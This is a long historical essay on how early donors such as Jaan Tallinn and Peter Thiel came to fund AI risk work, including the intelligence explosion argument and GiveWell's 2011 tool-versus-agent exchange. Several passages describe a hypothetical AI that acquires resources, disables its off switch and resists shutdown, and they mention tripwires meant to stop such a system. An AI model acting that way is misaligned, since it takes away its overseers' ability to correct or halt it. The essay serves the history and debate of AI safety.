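# How the First Major Funders of AI Risk Work Were Persuaded

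## What was the worry, and who paid for work on it before 2009?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity, mainly by pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Between 2000 and 2017, a handful of wealthy people began to pay for work on it. They included Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype; Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX; and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The earliest money went to one small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, which then hoped to build the kind of AI it now warns against.

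A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. People might not have to design one themselves. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and later writers also call it recursive self-improvement. People disagree about how fast it would happen. If it took days or months, there would be little time to notice and correct a fault in the first machine.

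The main worry is that an AI system will have the wrong goals. How capable a system is does not determine which goals it has. An AI whose only goal was to prove a hard theorem would have reason to acquire more computers and to stop anyone from switching it off, because both would help it finish the proof, so it could do great harm without malice. The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend. In the 2000s it was usually called "Friendly AI", and around 2015 many researchers called it "value alignment".

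An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Such risks matter for philanthropy because the stakes include everyone who might live later, so even a modest probability can seem to justify spending a great deal of money to reduce it.

### An institute for building AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old self-taught AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on July 27, 2000, with the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. "Singularity" was the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's word for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, after which he thought attempts to foresee the future would fail.

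The founders wanted this to happen. Yudkowsky had started a mailing list in 1999 to serve "the common goal of reaching the Singularity", and on the first day of 2000 he published a document called "The Plan to Singularity". Both are in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that cites the institute's archived web pages and tax forms. On its tax form for 2000, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In July 2001 it began work on a programming language, Flare, as a step towards building such a machine, but it dropped the project in 2003.

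The institute's website still had that tone in April 2006, when a critic quoted lines from it in the comments under *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging! One line asked "Why is the Singularity worth doing?" Another compared "sparking the Singularity" to any other grand challenge that someone has to take on. The critic complained that an organisation that would go ahead only if it could do so safely would not write like this.

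Brian and Sabine Atkins were the first people to fund the work regularly. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that he had been receiving $24,000 a year and a rent-free place to live on property the couple owned. In November 2002 a series of personal financial problems forced them to stop. Brian Atkins stressed that their opinion of the institute had not changed. An earlier donor covered the next four months. Yudkowsky estimated that replacing the whole arrangement would cost about $32,000 a year, and said he would live on savings if he had to.

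His guess about where new money might come from proved fairly accurate. Most large foundations, he wrote, had committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought funds "controlled by one or two founders who can make fast personal decisions" were better prospects, and individuals better still.

### How Yudkowsky came to see a danger

Yudkowsky at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and act on it. On that view, the fastest route to superintelligence was also the kindest, and caution would only delay the benefits. Between 2000 and 2003 he gave up this assumption and came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His long paper "Creating Friendly AI", from June 2001, treats benevolent goals as something a designer has to build in. At that stage he still saw safety as one engineering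 task within the project of building superintelligence.

A second, deeper change came when Yudkowsky understood that a person could do everything he was supposed to do and "Nature was still allowed to kill you", as he described in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He wrote that he had avoided revising his plans for six years, and now had to stop and say "I'm not ready." If the six years began with the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity", in November 1996, the change came in late 2002, which is also the date a reader gave in the comments. The Atkinses' money ran out at about the same time, though nothing suggests that one caused the other.

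He still thought he should work on AI. In December 2002 he wrote that he would be glad to see research on enhancing human intelligence instead, if anyone would fund it with at least $100 million a year. But nobody was offering that money, and computers kept getting faster.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who would soon co-found DeepMind, raised a basic objection to the 2008 essay. He thought that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on friendliness first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even a handful of basic problems, which looked to him like "automatic killers". He argued that other people's hurry did not make the task any easier. Legg answered that his objection still held, because a small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with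 fewer of the available methods, and its work would probably not affect the outcome. Both men may have been right, in which case a cautious group that lost the race would protect nobody unless the winner used its results.

Another reader, Phil Goetz, compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. Nick Tarleton answered that the wager fails because there is no good reason to prefer one god's promises to another's, and that the case for Friendly AI does not share this flaw. Carl Shulman added that some extinction risks, such as asteroids, have measurable odds and can clearly be reduced with money, so donors should fund work on those instead if the danger from AI were improbable enough. To justify funding the Singularity Institute, a donor therefore needed reason to think that the probability of an AI disaster was not tiny and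 that the institute could lower it. In 2008, the institute could offer little beyond argument for either claim.

MIRI has since followed its founder in concluding that human extinction is the default outcome, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. Donors who gave to the organisation in 2001, 2006 and 2016 could therefore have held three quite different opinions.

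### Peter Thiel's money

After the Atkinses withdrew, the institute lived on small donations. A challenge grant in the summer of 2004 raised $35,000 in three months. Tyler Emerson had become executive director in March 2004 and gave the institute a more conventional organisation and a gentler slogan; *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004) presented it as "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research". In February 2005 he moved it from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Peter Thiel lived.

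Thiel had co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook, and he ran a hedge fund, Clarium Capital. It is not certain when he met Yudkowsky. Thiel has said his interest in "all these things" began around 2003, but the institute was still in Georgia then, and his first recorded gift dates from the end of 2005. A meeting in 2005, after the institute moved, fits the dates better.

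That first gift was an offer to match other people's donations, up to $100,000, between December 20, 2005 and February 19, 2006. Larger figures sometimes appear, but the institute called the drive the "2006 $100,000 Singularity Challenge". Other donors gave enough to claim the full match, so the drive raised $200,000, half of it from Thiel. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the Wikipedia article, the institute planned to spend the money on full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford. Thiel joined its board of advisors on February 13, 2006.

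A bigger drive followed in May 2007, with a target of $400,000 in matching money. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported that Thiel was backing it, and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* credited him with the whole match. However, the institute's appeal thanked its "matching fund donors", in the plural. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* attributes half of the sum to him, which would reconcile the two accounts. The same page puts the Thiel Foundation's total giving to the institute at more than $1,627,000. That figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with donations continuing until 2015.

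It was transformative for an organisation of this size. When GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, asked about its finances in February 2011, the institute was paying Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year and had a president, a chief operating officer and a house full of research fellows.

Thiel's other contribution was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded it in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program co-hosted the first one, on May 13, 2006. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, told readers of a mailing list that seats were filling quickly. Thiel helped to open the day, and the programme included a talk on AI and existential risks by Bostrom, who had named that category of risk, so Thiel could have heard the argument from him directly.

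Over the years, speakers at the Summits covered longevity, brain scanning, robot cars, venture capital and the history of violence, so these were not conferences about danger. They also brought people together. Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, who later founded the Future of Life Institute with others, both spoke in 2011. Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010 and, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, met Thiel at the conference and secured his backing for DeepMind there. An event run by an institute for safe AI thus helped one of the leading companies building AI get funding. The institute handed the Summit over to Singularity University in December 2012, and one supporter, Joshua Fox, said the Summit had always been off-topic.

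### What Thiel thought he was paying for

A biographical note on Thiel at Cato Unbound, a libertarian online magazine, says the Singularity Institute "promotes the development of artificial intelligence". The note is undated, but it mentions the Seasteading Institute, which was founded in 2008, so it was written in 2008 or later. It gives no hint that the Singularity Institute saw AI as a hazard. Several years later SMU, a university in Dallas, published a biography saying that Thiel "funds the artificial intelligence research" of the Singularity Institute, which had already changed its name. The subject's own office usually writes or at least sees such notes, so these two suggest that Thiel's staff did not think the danger worth mentioning. They are not good evidence of much more than that.

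Thiel's own words from the period are better evidence. Ronald Bailey interviewed him between sessions of the September 2007 Summit for Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* and asked why he supported the institute. Thiel called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he gave to causes that would benefit everyone but that no market would pay for, because the benefits were too diffuse or lay 20 to 40 years off. Governments and universities also neglected these causes, he said, because they were too odd. He named research on radical life extension as another example. In 2006 he had pledged a $3.5 million matching grant for it to the Methuselah Foundation, 35 times his offer to the Singularity Institute that year.

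He thought AI was dangerous, up to a point. He told Bailey that "there are obviously dangers in these technologies" and that he wanted to make sure "the technology arc is positive rather than negative". He declined to put a probability on a Singularity, but added that nobody could have put one on a communist revolution in the early 20th century either, "yet people would have done well to worry about that". This is a respectable argument for taking an unmeasurable risk seriously, and it is close to the one Yudkowsky was making.

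Thiel's remedy was nearly the reverse, "to just hit the accelerator really hard". Bailey brought up Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted scientists to relinquish AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology altogether. Thiel called this "not even wrong". He argued that if good people gave these technologies up, bad people would develop them, and that only a totalitarian world state could stop everybody at once. This is Legg's objection applied to free countries instead of research groups. It also assumes that whoever builds the machine will control it, which Yudkowsky no longer assumed.

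Thiel gave a talk at the same Summit on how an investor should think about the Singularity. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) recounts his advice to bet on a wildly successful outcome, since someone who correctly predicts the end of the world will still not make much money. He later argued in an essay that markets have the same reason to ignore the collapse of civilisation. This reasoning is about payoffs and does not address how likely doom is. One can read it as a case for charity, because only donors and governments will pay to reduce a risk that no investor can profit from predicting. Thiel's rule about giving where markets fail supports the same conclusion, though he does not seem to have made the connection.

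By 2009 Thiel was plainly more worried that the Singularity would not arrive than that it would do harm. Notaro (2009), in *Singularity Summit Coverage*, described how Thiel opened his talk by asking the audience to choose the greatest of seven threats to humanity. The list included unfriendly robots, bioterrorism, runaway nanotechnology, a totalitarian world government and the possibility that the Singularity would not happen soon enough. When someone asked what would happen if only the rich got the new technologies, Thiel answered that he worried more that the advances would not come at all. The New Atlantis reported that, on a panel with Yudkowsky at the same event, Thiel said that once he had learned about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". For Yudkowsky, that meant surviving AI, but Thiel's remarks that day fit a reading in which AI would save the world.

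Thiel gave his own summary at the Oxford Union in January 2023. In the transcript in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalls that the institute "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" and the view that "we need to progress faster", with a little care along the way. When he got back in touch with its people in 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and he felt the group had gone from transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits through technology, to something Luddite. He took Yudkowsky's April 2022 essay on helping humanity die with dignity as confirmation.

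Thiel has fallen out with the cause and has reasons to remember it differently, but his account of his own views closely matches what he said in 2007 and 2009, while he was still giving, even in its mention of the accelerator. His account of the institute is one-sided. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) advertised a meeting on the "promise and peril" of advanced AI and gave the institute's first goal as the science of safe advanced AI. The fundraising appeal that Thiel backed that year referred to "the opportunity and the risk". Even at Oxford he acknowledged that the early plan had involved working hard to make the machine friendly. The institute offered both speed and safety, and Thiel seems to have heard mostly the offer of speed.

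Thiel's later views have moved further from MIRI's, though they remain mixed. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) transcribes part of a 2024 podcast in which he said he disliked the effective altruists (members of a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good) but thought they were winning the arguments about AI. New Statesman (2025) quotes him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist".

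A gift to the Singularity Institute before 2009 shows that the giver thought machines smarter than people were possible, and worth influencing while the field was small, but not that the giver believed in AI risk. The Atkinses began giving when the institute planned to build such a machine as soon as possible, and their view of the danger is unknown. Thiel accepted that there was a danger and paid people who worked on it, but he feared delay more, and the institute was one of several long shots he funded. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* describes a fundraising evening in 2010 where he offered to match guests' donations to the institute on the same terms as donations to seven other groups, including one that promoted floating cities. When Tallinn publicly backed the institute in December 2010, an outsider could easily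 have assumed that he and Thiel had accepted the same argument.

The funders who came after Thiel said explicitly that they were paying to reduce the risk. These were their first gifts for that purpose, or in Tallinn's case the first with a public figure attached:

- Jaan Tallinn, December 2010: a joint offer with another donor, Edwin Evans, to match up to $125,000 in gifts to the Singularity Institute, which already counted him as a supporter.
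- Elon Musk, January 2015: $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants.
- Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, August 2015: about $1.2 million, through their foundation Good Ventures, to add to the same round of grants.

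## How did Yudkowsky's essays persuade Jaan Tallinn?

Jaan Tallinn found Yudkowsky's essays himself and made the first approach. He spent most of a year reading Yudkowsky's work and had a long meeting with him in California, almost certainly in 2009, before making his first donation to the Singularity Institute, of $5,000. His public matching offer followed in December 2010.

Tallinn studied physics in Estonia and spent the 1990s making computer games. He then worked with Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, first on the file-sharing program Kazaa and later on Skype. He told the online magazine Edge that he and the founders sold their shares when eBay bought Skype in September 2005. He stayed at the company, but he now had money and was starting to look for something else to do.

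According to Popular Science's 2018 profile *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. It predicted that superintelligence would end human civilisation in less than thirty years. Tallinn soon learned that Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 articles and blog posts, so he wrote a program that collected them, sorted them by date and formatted them for his iPhone. In April 2026, he said on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that the program also marked which of Yudkowsky's cryptic links were worth following and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying.

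After most of a year of reading, Tallinn emailed Yudkowsky. He introduced himself as one of Skype's founding engineers and called preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence "one of the top tasks for humanity". He was soon in the Bay Area for other meetings, and the two talked for four hours at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae. Yudkowsky recalled that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood the underlying concepts and the details", which he said was very rare. The $5,000 cheque followed. Tallinn said in 2026 that the meeting convinced him, but he had already accepted the main point when he wrote the email.

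Yudkowsky wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, when he wanted the Singularity to arrive as soon as possible. The essay could explain why Tallinn kept reading, but it probably didn't make him worried, because Yudkowsky's warnings came in later work. The program sorted everything by date, so Tallinn would have followed Yudkowsky's change of mind in roughly the order it happened.

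### When did it start?

Tallinn has given different dates for when he discovered Yudkowsky. In 2015 he told Edge that he began reading Yudkowsky in 2009, when a lawsuit between Skype's founders and its new owners kept Tallinn away from his daily work. In 2026 he thought it was 2008, or perhaps 2007, while he was still at Skype.

Tallinn has been more consistent about the date of the meeting. In both 2015 and 2026 he said it took place in 2009, and the Popular Science profile also places it nine years before 2018. If he read for most of a year before the meeting, he must have started in 2008 or very early in 2009. The lawsuit probably gave him more time to read essays he had already found.

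In 2018 Tallinn said that recursive self-improvement was the idea that had persuaded him most, and that he had read about it on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. This is compatible with the story about the 2007 essay, since Tallinn could have discovered Yudkowsky through the essay and been convinced by the blog. Yudkowsky published his main posts there on recursive self-improvement in November and December 2008. If those posts convinced Tallinn, they did so at the very end of 2008 or in 2009, even if he first read Yudkowsky in 2007.

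Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind may have made the danger feel closer, but it came too late to be the start of his concern. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote in Fortune that the investment "first ignited his concerns", and said the same of Musk. But DeepMind started only in 2010, and Tallinn believes he has known one of its founders, Demis Hassabis, since about 2011. By then he had met Yudkowsky, given money, and publicly endorsed the Singularity Institute.

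### The intelligence explosion, premise by premise

In his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good concluded that the first machine to surpass people at every kind of intellectual work would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was in favour of building one, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on doing so early.

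In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky addressed a question that Good had passed over. Evolution, science and industry also build on their own past results, so why would a self-improving AI be different? He answered that in all the earlier cases, whatever made the improvements stayed much the same. Evolution produced better brains by a method that hardly changed, and people used brains that hardly changed to produce better tools and science. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky expected this loop either to stall or to accelerate rapidly, and thought steady progress at a pace people could follow was unlikely.

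If each improvement an AI makes to itself allows it to find *k* further improvements of the same size, one initial improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total. If *k* is 0.5, the sum is 2, and if *k* is 0.9, the sum is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else runs out, such as computing hardware. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each fission sets off fewer than one more on average, and grows if each sets off more than one. Real improvements differ in size, and *k* would change over time, but most of the dispute is about whether it would stay above 1 for long.

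The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on four claims. The easiest to accept is that machines can be at least as intelligent as people. Sceptics pointed to the poor record of AI research, or to some basic difference between minds and computers. In a 2019 Palladium interview, *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'*, Tallinn replied that evolution had already built intelligence without understanding what it was doing, by applying a very simple procedure for what he called a trillion sunsets. Human engineers are much smarter than evolution, he said, and should need far less computation. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligent machines are impossible, but it doesn't show whether building them will take ten years or three hundred.

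The argument also requires AI to take over the work of improving AI. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people and their tools improve AI together, with the tools doing a growing share of the work, and that there is no single moment when AI takes over. Hanson had made a related objection on Overcoming Bias, arguing that progress usually comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations, so a single project was unlikely to leave the rest of the world behind.

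Tallinn took Drexler's picture seriously, and his own more recent explanations are closer to it. In 2026 he asked listeners to imagine an AI company that replaces its employees with AI one by one, and finally its chief executive, while its development work carries on. He pointed out that AI already helps to write the software used to train its successors and to design the chips they run on. That makes the feedback loop much easier to believe in than it was in 2008. But a loop that runs through companies and chip factories is slower and more visible than one inside a single machine, so people could have more time to notice a fault. Tallinn still thinks a much tighter loop inside a data centre is possible later.

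Each improvement might also be harder to find than the last, in which case *k* would fall below 1 and the process would stall. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had turned ape brains into human ones without any obvious slowdown. Tallinn offered newer evidence in Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). People he knew who trained large AI systems had told him that they did not yet see diminishing returns from adding computing power. He found this concerning, because diminishing returns would have suggested that researchers were still missing something fundamental and had time to spare. His evidence weakened one reason for calm, but it did not settle the value of *k*, because the returns from adding computing power are different from the returns an AI gets by redesigning itself.

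Finally, the result has to be bad by default and hard to reverse. Technology has usually turned out well, so people often assume it will continue to. In the Edge conversation, Tallinn attributed this record to buyers rewarding companies for making things people want. He argued that nobody can count on this incentive once a technology becomes powerful enough, or when an army develops it outside any market.

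Tallinn has given at least three answers to the objection that people could simply switch the machine off. In 2015 he said that a system able to model its makers would discover the off switch and have reasons to disable it. In 2021 he compared AI to nuclear weapons, which countries keep because they are in a race that none of them can leave on its own. In 2026 he gave the example of COVID, which nobody could switch off because it sustains itself. The 2021 answer is the most robust because it would hold even if the machine didn't resist. The other two depend on abilities that AI may not have, and Tallinn accepted in 2026 that people could still switch off current systems, which cannot yet maintain their own infrastructure.

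### Looking for bugs

Yudkowsky had no degree, and Tallinn had no training in AI research. In 2018, Tallinn said he read arguments like Yudkowsky's the way a programmer reads code. Years of programming had taught him what a fully specified thought is like, so he could ask whether a machine could in principle follow an argument or whether it relied only on metaphors. He looked for a bug, and if he couldn't find one, he assigned some probability to the argument being right.

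He had explained his reasons to Edge in 2015. He said philosophers test ideas against their intuitions, which vary between cultures, and a philosopher who can point to a program and say "This is what I mean" has a firmer basis than intuition. He also thought people dismissed unfamiliar dangers by matching them to something they already knew, and that they should go through the reasoning step by step, as engineers do for a rocket nobody has built before.

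This method is good for catching words that change meaning partway through an argument. Many people feel, for example, that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to hurt anyone. They are using "intelligent" to mean both skilled at reaching goals and wise about which goals to have. A programmer who tried to build such a machine would soon notice that code for reaching goals doesn't specify what those goals should be. Yudkowsky had made the same mistake in his early work and took years to find it.

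The method also doesn't depend on credentials, and this mattered in 2009. Tallinn recalled that AI researchers were then very dismissive of the idea that AI might be dangerous. Anyone who relied on their opinion would have stopped reading.

Reading an argument the way a programmer reads code is much less likely to expose a false premise than a mistake in the logic. A program can run perfectly on bad data, and the value of *k* is a fact about the world that nobody can find by inspecting an argument. Tallinn said that programmers learn humility because they are sure their code will work, run it, see it fail, fix it and see it fail again. This suggests that even with code, not finding a bug by reading is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Programmers find most of their mistakes by running the program, and nobody could test an intelligence explosion that way.

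Tallinn could only look for bugs in the arguments he read, and for most of a year he read mainly Yudkowsky. The program shortened the comment threads, which made them more readable, but it stopped where a critic raised a point that Yudkowsky never answered, even if the point was good. Hanson's replies were separate posts, and a program that collected only Yudkowsky's writing would not have gathered them.

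The method also doesn't show how much probability to give a bug-free argument. In May 2011 Tallinn told GiveWell that he put the probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning an intelligence explosion too fast for people to react to, in double digits for this century. Suppose that this requires the first three claims above: that intelligent machines are possible, that they take over AI research, and that the returns stay high. Someone who gives each claim a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at about 22%, while someone who gives each a 30% chance arrives at less than 3%, and neither has made a logical error. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, came to much the same conclusion after an exchange with Tallinn. In *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he traced their disagreements to matters such as how to handle uncertainty and low probabilities, and hardly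 at all to computer science.

The same rule later made Tallinn less sure of the original story. As more people entered the field and offered arguments he couldn't fault, he spread his probability over more scenarios. By 2018 he also took seriously a future in which AI systems reach human level but don't understand themselves well enough to improve quickly, yet still destabilise the world because people are no longer its best planners. He said he missed the days when there was one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong.

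### From $5,000 to about a million

Tallinn supported work on existential risk because he believed in the danger and thought he could make the most difference there. He calls himself a convinced consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results. He thought inequality and global warming were very important, but that he could do little about either. Hardly anyone was working on existential risk, and he had both money and a well-known name to offer.

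Tallinn's first public statement for the Singularity Institute appeared in MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010). He wrote that humans became the dominant species by being the most intelligent, and that "this century we are going to cede that crown to machines". He considered the institute's work enormously important because there would be only one chance to get the transition right, and he said he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the challenge as seriously. This is Good's argument with the control problem at its centre, and Tallinn stated it with more certainty than he did to GiveWell five months later.

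Other donors gave the full $125,000 by January 2011, and Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched it. MIRI announced in *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) that the drive had raised $250,000 for that year's operations. It is not clear how the two men divided their half.

By 2018, according to Popular Science, Tallinn had given more than $600,000 to MIRI and more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. He had also put close to $200,000 into starting a centre at Cambridge. His contributions to the three came to roughly $1.1 million over nine years, and he was supporting 11 organisations in all. He usually gave a new group a small amount and increased it if the group lasted and did useful work. In 2017 he decided to scale up, partly because he thought money might mean little after human-level AI arrived.

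The size of a gift doesn't reliably show what the donor believes. Thiel worried more about delay than about disaster, yet he had given MIRI, through his foundation, well over twice as much as Tallinn, who thought MIRI's subject was among the most important in the world.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

Tallinn told Edge that he also used his "street credibility" to get a hearing for the arguments, after taking them in and repackaging them in his own words. In 2018 he described this as attaching a brand to arguments that he believed were true but that people would not take seriously without one, and he gave the philosopher Huw Price as an example.

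In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in the New York Times, Price (2013) described sharing a taxi with Tallinn in the summer of 2011 and asking what he was working on. Tallinn replied that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Heart disease and cancer each cause very roughly a fifth of deaths in rich countries, so the remark fits the double-digit estimate Tallinn had given GiveWell in May 2011. Price added that Tallinn wasn't always so pessimistic.

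Price already knew about the intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone as worried about it as Tallinn, who was also a down-to-earth software engineer. Price was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, where he knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, who had been warning for years about the dangers of new technology, especially biotechnology. Price introduced Tallinn's and Rees's circles to each other. Tallinn's CV of May 2012, reproduced in Tartu Ülikooli Sihtasutus' *Jaan Tallinn* (2012), already lists him as co-founder of a "Cambridge Project for Existential Risk", which became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

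Price should have treated Tallinn's opinion as some evidence that the argument could survive a careful reading by someone who understands software. But Tallinn's success at building a telephone network was little evidence that he could predict how AI would develop. He had also taken the argument from Yudkowsky, so he had not identified the danger independently.

Price seems to have treated it as a reason to look into the matter himself, and he then made a more modest case. Human intelligence, he wrote, evolved under tight limits, such as the width of the birth canal and the body's supply of energy. It has barely changed for thousands of years, and it is the reason people dominate their environment. He thought technology might soon get round those limits, and he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come through in reasonable shape. This argument does not require a sudden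 intelligence explosion, so Hanson's and Drexler's objections weaken it much less. Price had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, but he agreed that precautions made sense, as seat belts do even when an accident is unlikely.

People continued to dismiss the danger despite the Cambridge name. Price (2023) was still responding to a Washington Post article that dismissed the danger as "purely hypothetical" and traced it to speculation on the margins of the tech world.

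By 2018 the centre had about twenty researchers, who also worked on climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons. Tallinn told Popular Science that those subjects were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people drawn in by a danger they already accepted would stay because of AI. But Price had met a Cambridge zoologist who was most afraid of engineered bacteria and found the risk from AI comparatively far-fetched.

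## Why did the same arguments fail with other wealthy people and with GiveWell?

Tallinn tried to bring other rich people into the field and mostly failed, and those who said no left no account of why. He also spent six weeks in 2011 arguing with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who then published a long, detailed case against donating to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky agreed that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but he doubted that the institute's work would make it any safer.

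### Tallinn's search for other donors

Early on, Tallinn made a list of things he could do about existential risk with his time and his well-known name. Recruiting wealthy people was near the top, because hardly any of them were paying attention to the subject. He took the list to Thiel, who told him, as Tallinn remembers it, that there was no point in talking to wealthy people. On a 2020 episode of Manifold, Tallinn said that Thiel had been right, that he himself had "very little to show for it", and that Musk and Moskovitz had become interested without his help.

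According to the transcript of that episode, Tallinn talked to "about a thousand billionaires". This is hard to believe, because the world had only about two thousand billionaires at the time. The number has not been checked against the recording, and the transcript contains mishearings elsewhere, such as "Meticulous" for the forecasting site Metaculus. Tallinn may also have been exaggerating, or counting rich people who weren't billionaires.

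He offered two explanations in the same conversation. The first was that people find it hard to fear something that has never happened. He said that even he had trouble feeling the danger, although he accepted the argument. The second was that people could dismiss any unfamiliar risk as science fiction.

Reputation probably mattered too. Individuals can be afraid of looking foolish, although Yudkowsky had expected them to be less afraid of it than foundations' committees. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Tallinn said that famous people's willingness to discuss strange-sounding subjects depended on the kind of reputation they had to protect. He had been trying out a less strange version of the argument, which presented AI as an environmental risk. If the temperature changed by a hundred degrees, everyone would die within minutes, and an AI would have no reason of its own to keep the temperature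 where people need it.

The argument was also hard to explain in a conversation. Tallinn himself had needed most of a year of reading to understand it. Someone who heard it from him once got the conclusion and a summary, and had little basis for judging them except whether Tallinn seemed sensible.

### Six weeks with GiveWell

GiveWell looked like a better audience because its staff examined arguments for a living and Karnofsky had known about the institute since 2007. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he added that he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

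He and Tallinn spoke by phone on May 10, 2011. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript and the emails they exchanged until June 24.

Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced any papers or tools that were likely to make AI safer. Tallinn said he didn't know its research well, and that its main contribution was pointing out the problem. He hoped it would go on to build tools such as "tripwires", which would shut an AI down if it started to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought it was much too early to build them, and compared it to trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he thought about it as a patient thinks about a terminal disease, or as someone thinks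 about defusing a bomb. He accepted that an early attempt might be wasted, but thought doing nothing was worse.

Amodei objected to the comparison with a bomb. He said there might not be a bomb, or it might look nothing like what people expected, and the steps they associated with defusing it might set it off. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened. This objection is harder to answer than the claim that the danger is improbable, because a donor who accepts it can think the danger may be real and still have no reason to pay for any particular remedy.

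Tallinn replied that human intelligence had transformed the planet over the last 100,000 years, so the burden of proof was on anyone who thought the institute's work could not be useful. But the power of intelligence is not evidence that a particular group knows how to control it.

### An AI like Google Maps

In the emails, Karnofsky raised the central disagreement. The institute assumed that a powerful AI would act on the world to reach its goals, and he asked why it couldn't just make predictions and report them. He argued that computers had become far better than people at arithmetic almost overnight, without rewriting their own code, and that the same might happen with prediction. Tallinn, who had been giving to the institute for about two years and had read mostly Yudkowsky, thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered".

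Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It works out a route and displays it, the user can change the destination or insist on a certain road, and the program never drives the car. On May 18 he wrote out how a much more powerful AI could work in the same way:

1. The user states a goal, and the program turns it into a scoring function, *U*.
2. For each action *a* on a list of possible actions, the program uses a fixed body of data, *D*, to predict the result, *P*(*a*, *D*).
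3. It gives each result a score, *U*(*P*(*a*, *D*)), and keeps the action with the highest one.
4. It shows the user that action and the consequences it expects.

Karnofsky called a program like this a tool. An agent would go through the same first three steps and then carry out the best action itself.

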